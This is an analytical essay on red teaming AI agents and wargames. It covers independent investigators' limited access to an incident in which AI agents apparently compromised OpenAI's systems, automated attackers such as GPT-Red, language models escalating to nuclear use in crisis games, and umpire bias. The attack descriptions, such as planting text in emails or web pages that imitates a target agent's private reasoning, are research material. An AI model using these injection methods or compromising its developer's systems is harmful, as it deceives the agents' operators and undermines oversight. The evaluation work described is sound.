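The scope left out several things that an outsider might want to know. OpenAI has said that related behaviour began in training in May and that the compromise of its own systems continued after 13 July, but the investigators could cover neither. They also could not assess OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation or its plans to prevent a repeat. (Forlini gives the period as 7 to 13 July, which is when nearly all the evidence dates from.)

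The investigators' access improved as the work went on. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit and at first provided about 285 transcripts, selected by its staff by searching for signs of intrusion. In their draft reports, the investigators pointed out the gaps. OpenAI invited them back twice and eventually supplied another, overlapping set of 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simpler and broader search. The investigators still could not query the main model involved or search OpenAI's systems themselves. Their free credits were for GPT-5.6 Sol, so they had to analyse much of the evidence using one of the other models involved.

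OpenAI allowed only thirty verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, whereas the private version of the report had more than a hundred. It also commented on the report's structure, emphasis and tone, and the investigators made some changes. They protected themselves with a statement at the top, in which they say that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions except where the text notes it. Other testers could easily do the same, so that readers who cannot see what was removed at least know whether the testers thought it mattered.

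Refusing a fee did not remove every incentive. Wijk and colleagues write that they knew their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. Any investigator who needs a developer's invitation will face the same pressure.

### Testers without an invitation

Outsiders can also test a released agent as ordinary customers, without asking the developer. But developers' terms of use often prohibit what a red team does, such as trying to make a model break its rules. A developer can then stop the test by suspending the tester's account or threatening legal action.

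In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that developers promise not to sue testers or suspend their accounts if they act in good faith and report their findings responsibly. Computer security offers a partial precedent. In 2022 the US Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security researchers under the main American law against hacking.

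Criminals might claim to be researchers to get legal protection. Conditions on that protection can deal with much of this, for example by requiring testers to avoid real customers' data and to tell the developer what they find before they tell the public. Someone who empties a shop's account and keeps the money would not qualify. A developer's promise of protection is weaker than a law because the developer can withdraw it, and neither gives testers more access than a customer has.

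### Auditors and resident evaluators

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Reuters reported the deadline in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The commitment is voluntary. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until the end of January 2027, so the auditors may start work before anyone has settled what they should check.

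There is good evidence that auditors can misreport when the companies they audit choose and pay them. Esther Duflo and colleagues ran a large experiment with industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, 2013). Plants there normally hired the auditors who measured their pollution. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the legal limit, and the plants went on to pollute less.

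The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much of the effect came from the appointment, the pay or the rechecking. Measuring smoke is also easier than judging an AI agent. Still, this is much stronger evidence than any of the military cases. The same arrangement would be possible for AI. The six companies could pay into a common fund, and someone else could assign the auditors and repeat a sample of their tests.

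Some members of the US Congress want to go further. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft that would place government evaluators inside AI companies. It had one Republican backer in early December, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Two rival proposals would also create a federal regulator and set up evaluations, but none of the three is law.

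Resident evaluators would not need an invitation from the company or be paid by it, but they would face other pressures. Sharing an office with the staff they supervise may lead them to see problems as the staff do, a common worry about the examiners whom American regulators station inside large banks. A later government could also cut the programme's resources, as happened to the Pentagon's test office. A law could guard against this by fixing the evaluators' funding for several years and giving them their own copies of the test data.

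### Whether outsiders know enough to attack well

Developers can object that independent teams will produce poor attacks. An outsider with a week and an ordinary account will spend most of that week learning what the company's own staff already know. Access clearly matters, since the attackers that beat KataGo and the poker programs knew far more about their targets than an ordinary opponent would. An independent team that finds no flaws because it knows too little about the system could even do harm if the developer advertises the result.

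The usual reply is that a red team can have an insider's access without reporting to the managers of the programme it tests. The best historical support is a US Navy programme, described by the Defense Science Board, that looked for ways an enemy might find American missile submarines. It began in the early 1970s and was still running in 2003. Its staff had detailed access to the submarine programme, stable funding and freedom to criticise. They reported to a senior official outside the submarine programme's management who could order corrections.

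This is a single long-lived programme that its reviewers admired, and nobody ran a version without those features for comparison. It also dealt with questions of physics, where a prejudiced team could not easily have imposed its preferred answer. But it shows that access and control can be separated for decades, even around some of the most secret equipment a country owns.

The separation is harder when the tested side grants access and can withdraw it, as OpenAI could. A contract can help if it lists in advance the models, data and staff time the team will get, and allows the developer to correct errors and protect secrets but not to remove findings. Secrecy is a legitimate concern for the developer, because a team that knows how to defeat an agent could leak the method.

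Giving a red team more access does not always make the test more realistic, since a fraudster who attacks a refund agent will not have its source code. The Defense Science Board suggests varying the access, which is easy to do when evaluating AI agents. One team might get only the chat window, a second the refund policy and list of tools, and a third everything the developer has. If the third team succeeds far more often than the first, the shop is relying on secrecy and would lose a lot of money if the details leaked or a dismissed employee used them.

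Evaluators could test the reply by extending the comparison of inside and outside teams suggested earlier. One inside team and one outside team would have full access, and a second team of each kind would have only an ordinary account. If the reply is right, access should explain most of the difference in what the teams find, and control should explain most of the difference in what reaches the published report.

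## AI systems in the role of opponent

Most of the red teams described so far consisted of people, and people who can play the role well are scarce. An expert on Russian strategy can play only a few games a year, and most people with the skill to attack an agent already have jobs. League and Dawson expect AI players to finish hundreds of games in hours, while human players need months to finish a few dozen. The value of those extra games depends on how well an AI can play Red.

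### An AI Russia in the Arctic

In November 2025 the National Security Institute at George Mason University ran a wargame in which ChatGPT 4.0 played Russia and fifteen defence attachés and senior officers from twelve NATO countries played Blue. In the scenario, Russia had anchored a drilling platform, with a naval escort, in Norway's economic zone near Svalbard.

*Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) explains how the institute built Red. The institute used the model as sold and wrote a prompt that set out Russia's priorities. The prompt gave a weight to each institution that influences Russian decisions, with the largest going to Putin's regime. These weights could change during play. For example, a violent act by NATO added 0.1 to the defence ministry's weight. A scoring rule penalised escalation according to the average risk of NATO retaliation, Chinese disapproval and unrest at home.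 Each turn the AI had to produce a single national decision, which a gamemaster checked for obvious errors but did not rewrite.

The AI playing Red coordinated its moves well. When Norway tried to board the platform, Red blocked the way with armed coast guard vessels, protested to the UN Security Council, banned exports of Arctic crude oil and released staged footage of the boarding. This gave the Blue players the kind of dilemma that an opponent is largely there to create: some wanted to press on, while others feared losing the public argument.

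Russia specialists who reviewed the game thought this Red was too sensible. It never made a nuclear threat or acted disproportionately. This was partly because the prompt penalised escalation and contained nothing about Putin's temperament or his fear of humiliation. Participants also noticed that Red sometimes kept up the pressure whatever NATO did, since changes of 0.1 hardly affected its behaviour. To that extent, it was closer to a scripted opponent than an adaptive one. Red also made factual mistakes that the gamemaster missed. It offered Poland better terms on liquefied gas that Russia does not sell to Poland, and it based a "Scientific Safety Zone" on a maritime convention that, as the Latvian attaché pointed out, does not provide for one.

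Wolfe says the game was not an evaluation of NATO's decisions, and that the accuracy of an AI adversary is inherently difficult to validate. The reviewers judged only whether Red's moves were plausible. No human team played Russia from the same starting position, so nobody knows which moves the AI missed. The game is reasonable evidence that a cheap AI opponent can give experienced officers difficult choices, but weak evidence that it can replace a human opponent.

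NATO's Joint Warfare Centre held its own trial on 28 November 2025. Its *From Strategy to Code* (2025) reports that AI systems playing a complete wargame by themselves produced a coherent story but made critical procedural errors. When staff supplied the rules in a structured format for a later session with human players, the AI followed them much better, though the centre gives no figures. Better formatting can probably fix many of the problems with rules, but it will not help an AI predict how a particular leader will react to an insult.

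### Whether language models escalate

The AI playing Russia was too restrained, but in the best-known studies of crisis games, language models showed too little restraint. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) summarises an early study in which all five models tested were prone to sudden, unpredictable escalation. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the 21 games.

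Payne's set-up explains some of this. The models chose from a fixed list of 30 actions. In some scenarios, Payne cast one side as the aggressor and warned it that "this opportunity may not come again". Twelve games had a deadline. To simulate accidents, the software occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more violent one. This happened at least once in 86 per cent of games. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out nuclear wars resulted from these replacements, although the actions it had chosen were already extreme.

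The deadlines seem to have mattered most for GPT-5.2. It used tactical nuclear weapons in all eight of its appearances with a deadline and in one of the six without a deadline. The only game without nuclear use was one that GPT-5.2 played against itself with no deadline. Payne notes that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed. Claude Sonnet 4 escalated about as far with a deadline as without. No model ever chose any of the eight actions that conceded something to the other side, even when losing.

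League and Dawson's models avoided war until Red received an explicit goal. They differed from Payne's models in two main ways: they set their own goals at first, and they described their moves freely instead of choosing from a list. League and Dawson propose running one scenario a few hundred times with one model, varying these two features separately. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, offer a different explanation. Strategists have published much more about threats and resolve than about how to back down, and the models learned from that writing. Both explanations could be correct, since an aggressive goal may bring out habits that a model picked up in training.

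Some games reward escalation. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), only the model's side has nuclear weapons, the other side cannot retaliate, and a launch wins the game. A model that launches is responding correctly to the rules, so the launch is poor evidence of what it would do if the enemy could strike back.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models single multiple-choice questions instead of a continuing game, and collected about 380,000 answers. On the escalation questions, every model chose nuclear use less than 2 per cent of the time and nuclear threats 8 to 22 per cent of the time. Part of the gap between this result and Payne's comes from counting answers rather than games. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns with two players, or some 31 decisions. If each decision had an independent 2 per cent chance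 of being a nuclear strike, 47 per cent of games would include one. The rest must come from other differences, such as the scenarios, the models and an opponent that hits back.

Jensen and colleagues also found that the models chose a nuclear threat or strike in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. These differences may partly reflect real doctrine. When asked the same escalation question five times, a model gave the same answer every time in only 43 per cent of cases. An organiser who uses an AI Red therefore needs to run the game several times. The organiser also needs more than one model because, as League and Dawson argue, repeated runs of a single model do not remove its bias.

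Panda and Reddie argue that games between AIs provide information about AIs and not about people. They would rather use a model as an assistant, for example to help human players think through an adversary's likely responses. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* likewise argues that abstract games between models give limited insight into real escalation, and favours concrete scenarios informed by exercises with people. This objection has less force when evaluators use an AI to attack an AI agent. A Red player representing Russia has to act as Russia would, but an attacker testing an agent only has to find real weaknesses. If it finds a way to take money from an agent running a shop, that weakness is real whether or not a human thief would have thought of it.

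### How an automated attacker works

Most automated attackers repeat four steps. Suppose one is trying to cheat a refund agent:

1. **Propose.** The attacker writes a message saying that the parcel arrived empty.
2. **Try.** The software sends the message to the agent in a fresh copy of the shop.
3. **Judge.** A program checks whether the shop paid out.
4. **Revise.** If it did not, a critic works out why. Perhaps the agent asked for a photograph, so the next attempt includes one.

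The loop ends when an attack succeeds or the attacker runs out of attempts. This loop makes the attacker adaptive, though the organisers still choose its goal and where it may attack.

OpenAI built such an attacker, GPT-Red, by training a version of GPT-5.5 against many defending models that were learning at the same time (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, *GPT-Red*, 2026). GPT-Red can plant text in one place that the target will read, such as an email or a web page, and test drafts on the target before submitting a final version. In an experiment with an untrained attacker, revising one attack repeatedly worked better than sending the same number of unconnected attempts. Training GPT-Red took about as much computing power as the equivalent stage of training for one of OpenAI's main models, so a strong AI opponent can take a great deal to build, even though it needs little to run.

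The critic and the proposer need not be the same AI. *The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer* (Kang, Rawls and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of three arrangements on simulated business software. The same model filled every role, either in the session that had just been attacked or in a separate one.

| Who explains the failure | Who writes the next attack | Attacks that succeeded |
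|---|---|---|
| A separate session | A separate session | 57.3% |
| The attacked agent | A separate session | 63.2% |
| The attacked agent | The attacked agent | 46.2% |

The attacked agent was the better critic because its session still contained everything that had happened, including its own reasoning. Removing the reasoning lowered the success of later attacks by 6 to 17 percentage points. But when the agent also had to write the next attack on itself, it refused in 47.8 per cent of tasks, up from 13.9 per cent. One version of GPT-5.1 refused in only 3.6 per cent of tasks, but the success rate of its direct attacks still fell from 85.5 to 60.6 per cent because its proposals were weaker.

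The best of the three arrangements also came first in a smaller test on GPT-5.5, although the other two swapped ranks in three of its four settings. The detailed results are less reliable because the appendix gives two kinds of business software identical figures in nine categories of direct attack, probably by mistake. A developer whose agent withstands an automated attacker should check how often the attacker refused or barely tried, since either can make a weak agent look robust.

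### What the instructions change

People still write the instructions for automated attackers. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 with human attackers and 190 with automated ones. The instructions ranged from a single sentence to more than five hundred words. AI attackers usually received a role to play, while people received an objective and often a list of things they must not do.

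The team then rewrote five instructions from real human exercises into 45 versions and gave them to one AI attacker, which made 22,500 attacks on five models. Attacks succeeded 21.7 per cent of the time when the instructions included worked examples and 14.4 per cent when they did not. They succeeded 15.1 per cent of the time when the instructions defined the harm and 18.7 per cent when they left it undefined. Both comparisons rest on only five original texts, which also differed in other ways.

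The evidence on the choice of topic is better because the researchers varied the topic deliberately. A typical change of topic, such as from physical to psychological harm, changed the attackers' odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, compared with 1.31 for a typical change of target model. A developer who writes the instructions for an outside red team therefore keeps considerable influence over what the team finds. All the attackers in this experiment were AIs, and Feffer and colleagues did not test whether people respond to instructions the same way.

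### Correlated blind spots

An agent and its attacker have correlated blind spots if the attacker tends to overlook the tricks that fool the agent. This could easily happen when the same model underlies both. If the model has never learned that a courier's report can be forged to support a false claim, the agent will accept a forged report, but the attacker will not try forging one, so the test will not reveal the weakness.

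Suppose the agent falls for a share *a* of all possible tricks, the attacker fails to think of a share *m*, and the correlation between the two failures is ρ. The share of tricks that would work but that the test misses is then:

*a* × *m* + ρ × √(*a*(1 − *a*) × *m*(1 − *m*))

In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) use this formula for pairs of AI judges that accept the same false claim. Using one method of reading the judges' internal activity, they found an average correlation of 0.36 within a model family and 0.26 across families. The table uses those correlations for an agent that falls for 30 per cent of tricks. The other figures in the table are invented.

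| Attacker | Tricks it fails to think of | Correlation | Working tricks the test misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shared blind spots | 30% | 0 | 9.0% |
| Same family as the agent | 30% | 0.36 | 16.6% |
| Another family, equally skilled | 30% | 0.26 | 14.5% |
| Another family, less skilled | 40% | 0.26 | 17.8% |

Using an attacker from a different model family helps a little here, but not enough to make up for the attacker being less skilled. Gorbett and colleagues found similar results. Pairing judges from different families reduced the share of false claims that both accepted only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent, and the share rose slightly with a second method.

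Models from different companies also make many of the same mistakes. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites two studies in which such models gave identical wrong answers more often than expected by chance, and warns that counting providers may overstate how diverse a group of models is. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, even after allowing for their accuracy. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. These correlations are less worrying than they look, because an unexpected event makes every sensible forecaster, human or AI, wrong in the same direction.

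The evidence so far concerns models that answer questions or judge claims, and there is little evidence about attackers. Kang and colleagues used the same model in every role, and Wallace and colleagues tested GPT-Red mainly on other GPT models, so neither study shows whether an attacker from another family would find different weaknesses. Wallace and colleagues found that attackers trained against a single defender often settled on a narrow kind of attack. An attacker trained against nine defenders tailored its attacks to each, and those attacks did not always work on the others.

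An attacker from the same model family as its target could even have an advantage. One of GPT-Red's most effective techniques is to plant text that imitates the target's private reasoning, so that the target treats the attacker's instructions as its own conclusions. A related model may be better at this imitation.

A fair experiment would build one agent and one attacker from each of two model families and run all four pairings with equal access and time. If each attacker missed more kinds of weakness in the agent from its own family than in the other agent, after adjusting for the attackers' skill and the agents' overall weakness, that would be good evidence of shared blind spots.

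### When an AI opponent is enough

An AI attacker is enough when the evaluators already know what a successful attack would look like, a program can recognise one, and the test needs many attempts. One example is checking each new version of a refund agent for known kinds of fraud. GPT-Red found working attacks in more scenarios than human red-teamers had when both targeted GPT-5.1. But those scenarios came from a contest for people, and GPT-Red only had to write new attacks to fit them. Wallace and colleagues accept that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not.

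When evaluators do not yet know what to look for, or when Red has to behave like a particular government or criminal group, they need human opponents. They also need a new opponent, human or AI, when the agent has trained against the existing one. GPT-Red succeeded less than 4 per cent of the time against GPT-5.6, which had learned from its attacks. As with the repaired Go programs, this result does not show how GPT-5.6 would do against an attacker newly trained to beat it.

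A developer can compare an AI attacker with people by giving a human team the same agent to attack, with the same access and time, without showing the team what the AI found. If the people find several kinds of fraud that the AI missed, it is not reassuring when the AI alone finds nothing. The overlap between two teams' findings can also be used to estimate how many weaknesses remain undiscovered, and this estimate is better with one human team and one AI than with two related AIs. A developer can also plant a few known flaws in a test copy of the agent and see which ones the people and the AI each find.

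A wargame has no takings to check, as a shop does, so organisers have to compare the moves themselves. They could stop a game at the same point for a human Red and an AI Red, ask each for its next move, and show both moves to experts without saying which is the AI's. The experts could still prefer the wrong move, but they would have a human Red for comparison, which the Arctic game lacked.

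## How umpires bias wargames

An opponent's moves achieve only what the umpire allows, however good the opponent is. At Millennium Challenge 2002, for example, the control cell's count of lost ships replaced a naval officer's much higher count. How bias enters a game depends on how its umpires reach their rulings.

### Rigid, semi-rigid and free adjudication

In rigid adjudication, the rules or a computer settle every result. In free adjudication, the umpires use their own knowledge to decide what happens. In semi-rigid adjudication, the umpires use a formal system but can adapt or override its results. These definitions follow *Adjudication in Wargaming for Discovery* (Turnitsa, 2016).

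Prussian wargames began with rigid rules. Reisswitz's tables converted a dice roll into casualties according to the troops, the range and the terrain. *A Game of Contexts* (Schuurman, 2019) describes how officers turned against such tables in the 1870s, after Prussia's victories over Denmark, Austria and France. One of them, Jakob Meckel, complained in 1873 that the calculations slowed games and kept umpires from passing on what they knew about war.

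Meckel also thought the results were wrong. In his example, three platoons attack two across open ground while the defenders fire from a strong position. If the attackers lose a third of their men on the way, the two sides are equal in number when they meet, and the attackers have a good chance of winning under the rules. Meckel argued that their morale would have suffered long before then.

The three methods can be compared on this attack, using invented odds and platoons of 60 men:

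- **Rigid.** The attackers start with 180 men and lose 60, so 120 meet 120. The table gives equal forces an even chance, and the umpire rolls a die. The attack succeeds half the time.
- **Semi-rigid.** Meckel wanted the umpire to stop after each stage, judge the attackers' condition and choose the odds for the next roll. Suppose they have a chance of 1/2 of crossing the first stretch in good order, 1/3 for the second and 1/6 for the final assault. The attack then succeeds 1/2 × 1/3 × 1/6 = 1/36 of the time, or about 3 per cent.
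- **Free.** The umpire rules that the attack stops 200 metres short and explains why after the game. Another umpire might decide that the defenders were low on ammunition and let the attack succeed.

Under the semi-rigid method, an umpire who favours the attackers can help them a good deal without breaking a rule. If the umpire leaves the chance of success at 1/2 for each of the three stages, the attackers' overall chance rises from 3 to 12.5 per cent.

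Meckel's method probably made games even slower. In 1876 Julius von Verdy du Vernois, a senior staff officer, published a version without dice or tables. He based it on the staff ride, in which officers moved imaginary troops over real ground. The umpire of a staff ride decided the battles as he saw fit, but had to defend his decisions in the discussion afterward. Verdy's version was simple to play and suited an army that wanted officers to think for themselves. Other authors warned that it needed very good umpires, and some recommended that ordinary regiments keep the rigid game.

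Free adjudication is no longer clearly faster than applying fixed rules. A good computer model can now apply complicated rules quickly, so Turnitsa counts the umpires' time, as well as their biases, among the main drawbacks of free adjudication. Free adjudication is still better at handling moves that the rules' writers did not foresee, which matters if the opponent is there to think of such moves.

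Rigid rules do not remove human judgement either. OPAnalytics' *Adjudication*, course notes for the Australian Defence Force, points out that fixed ratings for each unit only move the need for good judgement from the umpire to the game's designer. But the designer makes those decisions before anyone knows who is losing.

The umpiring method also limits what a game's result can show. Rubel (2006) argues in *The Epistemology of War Gaming* that analysts can learn from the outcome of a rigid game if its rules represent reality well. In a free game, the umpires may start from the situation the organisers need next and work backward to the battles that would produce it. Rubel, who chaired the wargaming department at the US Naval War College, thinks such a game can still reveal defects in a plan but cannot show who would win.

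### The adjudicator as the dominant player

Stephen Downes-Martin's argument that the adjudicator dominates a wargame applies mainly to games about unfamiliar problems. Downes-Martin (2011), in *Adjudication*, builds it roughly as follows:

1. In ordinary battles, umpires can rely on physics and on statistics from many past fights.
2. For a new kind of problem, such as information warfare during a regional nuclear conflict, no such statistics exist.
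3. The umpires therefore have to decide what could happen, which of those things did happen and what to tell each side.
4. They know no more about the problem than the players do. If they or their advisers did, the organisers should have made them the players.
5. The players can respond only to what the umpires tell them.

He concludes that the umpires are players themselves, and the dominant ones. The fourth premise is the weakest, because umpires usually see both sides' plans and can be better informed about the game without being better strategists. But the conclusion hardly depends on that premise, since umpires who knew much more than the players would have just as much power, though they might use it better.

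Downes-Martin needs more than the umpires' power to show that their rulings are unreliable. He cites research suggesting that senior, experienced people, who often serve as umpires, overestimate their control over events. He also lists three conditions found in nearly all cases of scientific fraud: the researchers think they already know the answer, their careers are under pressure, and nobody expects to reproduce their results exactly. Wargames often meet all three. These points show that umpires have the opportunity and sometimes a motive to favour a result, but not how often they do.

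A Cold War game shows how much a small decision by the control cell can matter. *War Gaming Research Forum Adjudication Approaches* (Burns, Berbrick and colleagues, 2022) summarises a talk by the political scientist Reid Pauly, who studied the archives of games in which American officials and experts faced nuclear crises and found that players seldom used nuclear weapons. In one of the exceptions, the team playing the Soviet Union had written an order for a pre-emptive strike as a contingency, but never got the chance to give it. A member of Pauly's audience suggested that the control cell should have asked the team whether it wanted to go ahead, since drafting such an order is much easier than giving it. An analyst who counted this game as the players' decision to use nuclear weapons might be counting the control cell's decision.

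At the same forum, Pete Pellegrino argued that people should focus on the players' decisions rather than the umpires' results. His argument is a good reason not to treat a game's outcome as a forecast, but it does less to address the problem of umpire bias, because each ruling changes the situation in which the players make their next decision.

Downes-Martin's remedy is for analysts to study the umpires as they study the players. The analysts would record what the umpires believed, why they ruled as they did and what they meant to convey to the players through their rulings, then compare this with what the players understood. In his own example, a nuclear game that the Naval War College ran in 2009, the analysts collected this information about the players but not about the umpires, so the game did not test the part of the remedy that deals with bias.

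Downes-Martin (2013), in *Adjudication*, limits the argument to games that explore new problems, not those that teach officers about familiar ones. Similarly, a grader who can check a shop's takings has a more reliable basis for a score than one who has to judge how a foreign government would react.

### The games before Midway

In early May 1942 the Japanese navy rehearsed its plan to capture Midway, an American base in the Pacific, in four days of wargames aboard the battleship *Yamato*. Rear Admiral Matome Ugaki, chief of staff of the Combined Fleet, presided. He overruled an umpire during the games, according to a book by two Japanese officers, Mitsuo Fuchida and Masatake Okumiya. *More Midway and the Fixed Wargame Hypothesis* (2011), a post on a naval wargaming blog, quotes their account at length.

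In the game, bombers from Midway attacked the Japanese carriers while the carriers' own aircraft were away. Okumiya, an umpire, rolled dice and ruled that nine bombs had hit, sinking the *Akagi* and the *Kaga*. Ugaki reduced the nine hits to three, which left the *Kaga* sunk but the *Akagi* only slightly damaged. The *Kaga* then reappeared in the next part of the games, which covered later invasions in the South Pacific. Fuchida and Okumiya say that Ugaki's side also altered rulings on air combat, always in Japan's favour. A month later, American aircraft destroyed both ships and two other carriers in the real battle.

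The evidence for this story is thin. The Naval War College Museum's *You Sank My Aircraft Carrier!* (2021) notes that no records of the game survive and that Fuchida was wrong about other events. For instance, he claimed that Japanese aircraft were minutes from taking off when the American dive bombers arrived, but official records show they were still in their hangars. The museum calls Fuchida the only eyewitness to have written about the game, though his co-author seems to count as another, since he was the umpire whom Ugaki overruled. But the two men wrote their book together, so their accounts are not independent, and the museum suggests that they may have wanted to shift blame for the defeat onto Ugaki.

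Even if the story is true, Ugaki may have been right about the hits. The museum says the bombers in the game were attacking from high altitude, and when American B-17s did this in the real battle, they hit nothing. Rubel, in a passage the blog quotes, calls the umpires "perfectly justified" because they kept a game about capabilities from becoming one about dice.

Elsewhere Rubel describes a teaching game in which a small fleet crushed a larger one thanks to five rolls in a row of one or two on a ten-sided die. The chance of this in any particular five rolls is 0.2⁵, or about 3 in 10,000, but the chance of such a run somewhere in a game with 200 rolls is about 5 per cent. Umpires who run many games will therefore see freak results and need a policy for handling them.

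The policy has to treat both sides alike. Suppose the roll of a six-sided die decides how many bombs hit in each raid, so the average is 3.5. If the umpire lowers every five and six to a four and raises every one and two to a three, the average stays the same. If the umpire only lowers the high rolls, it falls to 3. Each change might look reasonable alone, and only a list of all the changes would reveal the bias. The claim that rulings always changed in Japan's favour is therefore more serious than the nine hits, but nobody can check it without records.

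A second set of games in late May counts against the idea that the staff simply fixed every result. According to the blog, the American carriers came out to fight, and Japan lost one carrier and had two damaged. There is no suggestion that anyone overturned the result. Naval History and Heritage Command's *H-006-1* tells a more dramatic story, in which the officer playing the Americans did what the American admiral later did and an umpire ruled it "impossible". The blog traces a similar story to a second-hand report in a 1946 pamphlet and says historians should discount it.

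Rubel thinks the planners' response to one question did more damage than any ruling. Someone asked during the games what would happen if American carriers ambushed the Japanese carriers during their raid on Midway. Rubel says the planners ignored the question and did not even order more searches. According to the blog, however, they did tell the carrier commander to keep half of his torpedo planes ready to attack ships. Even accurate umpiring would have done little good if the planners had no time to change the plan.

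### Rank, sponsors and honest mistakes

The German army's annual manoeuvres used real troops, but umpires still ruled on the fighting. Kaiser Wilhelm II liked to command a side himself, and officers expected it to win. By his own account, Helmuth von Moltke the younger complained to the Kaiser in 1905 that such results were destroying officers' confidence in the exercises. The Kaiser stopped commanding a side after Moltke took over the General Staff in 1906. This is the plainest case of deference to rank, because the expected winner depended on who was in command rather than on a plan the army wanted to prove.

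Deference to rank can even harm the sponsor, the person or organisation that commissions a game. In *The Three Witches of War Gaming*, Downes-Martin (2014) recalls watching a retired three-star officer redesign a game in progress. The game director did not stop him, and the changes seriously damaged the results for the sponsor, a serving four-star officer.

Wanting a particular result can influence a game even if no one falsifies a ruling. In 2000 the Naval War College ran a large game to study fast decision-making by commanders linked through computer networks. The control cell played the national leaders who had to authorise any attack. Under pressure from the game's directors, it approved attacks so quickly that Blue struck first and won a crushing victory. The organisers concluded that speed of command was very valuable. Rubel thinks this conclusion was invalid because the leaders behaved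 unrealistically.

Umpires can also bias a game by honest mistake. In Rubel's example, an umpire looks up an engagement in the wrong table, which taints every decision that depends on the result. Weuve, Perla and colleagues (2004), in *Wargame Pathologies*, add that umpires who do not understand a model's limits tend to trust it too much. They also warn against borrowing a model from another game, because a rough model of air combat may be adequate in a game about supplies but not in one about air combat.

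| Cause | How organisers could detect it |
|---|---|
| Deference to rank | Exchange the commanders and see whether the rulings follow the senior one |
| The sponsor's wish | Have umpires rule on the same moves without knowing which concept the sponsor favours |
| Honest error | Compare the rulings with data from real events, since the error may remain whoever plays or pays |

All three causes could have affected the Midway games. Ugaki outranked the umpire, his own headquarters had produced the plan, and the original ruling probably overrated the bombers. We therefore cannot infer from his decision alone why he made it.

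### Rules that are consistent and wrong

Organisers who distrust umpires may rely entirely on rules. This prevents an umpire from favouring the admiral, but any mistake in the rules will recur in every game. People may then take the agreement between results as a sign of accuracy.

Weuve and colleagues describe an example from NAVTAG, a computer game the US Navy once used for training. The game normally ran in two-minute turns but switched to thirty-second turns when missiles were approaching. One officer kept his radars off until he saw the change, then turned them on and shot at the missiles. The software applied its rules consistently, but the shorter turns gave him a warning that no ship would get at sea.

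Bad data can have the same effect. A wargame that used the hit rate from the Sparrow missile tests described earlier would have given Blue about seven kills for every ten missiles, while real crews in Vietnam got fewer than one. Free adjudication would have helped only if the umpire had reason to doubt the tests.

### What the handbooks recommend

Verdy's umpires had to explain their decisions after the game, and modern guides call for written explanations. Hanson (2016), in *Improving Operational Wargaming*, accepts that umpires may sometimes change a result, for example to correct a gross error, but says they must document the change and the reason. Downes-Martin also wants the game report to state who demanded any change to the design and what effect it had. Recording the reasons gives reviewers something to check, but it does not prevent bias, because a clever umpire can justify nearly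 anything.

**Panels.** Professional Wargaming's *Dice, Risk & Adjudication*, a set of slides from the UK Defence Academy, lists both a "military judgement panel" and the "senior officer present" among the ways to decide a result. A panel's ruling can simply be the senior member's opinion if the junior members wait to hear it before giving their own. Each member should therefore write down a ruling before the discussion starts.

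Changing the umpires between games stops one person's opinions from shaping a whole series, but it helps only if the new umpires think differently from the old ones. Rubel describes an organisation that gave more weight to findings that recurred across its games. The same senior experts attended one game after another and made similar comments, and some findings recurred only for that reason.

The Defence Academy slides advise organisers to ask for a percentage when an expert says something is "definitely" going to happen or is "impossible". Matrix games use probabilities in this way. Players argue for and against a move, the umpire turns the arguments into a probability, and a dice roll decides whether the move succeeds. A figure of 70 per cent is easier to challenge than a flat statement that the attack succeeds. It also separates the umpire's judgement from the luck of the roll.

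**Review of the rulings.** OPAnalytics recommends keeping records that let analysts trace a strange result to its source. Organisers can also replay the game from a disputed ruling, with a different decision, to test how much the outcome depended on it. But a player who lost by being too aggressive may be more cautious in the replay, so the new ruling may not be the reason for a different ending.

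Downes-Martin would also reduce the pressure on game directors by funding games from a budget the sponsor does not control. Burns and colleagues suggest asking players after each move what they intended and how they read the other side's actions. This helps umpires avoid ruling on a threat that the other side never noticed.

### Which remedies have been tested

Most of this advice comes from experience. Weuve and colleagues started from failures they remembered and say their approach is not strictly scientific. No published trial seems to have compared wargame umpires' rulings on the same moves with and without one of these remedies.

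Some of the remedies have better support from other fields. Barbara Mellers and colleagues (2014) ran a large forecasting tournament on world events and randomly assigned participants to different conditions. Short training in probability and working in teams both made forecasts more accurate. This is moderate evidence for percentages and panels, but the forecasters could learn from what happened, whereas an umpire in a game about a future nuclear war never finds out whether an estimate of 70 per cent was right. The experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat supports independent funding and rechecking, but there too inspectors could check the results by measuring the pollution.

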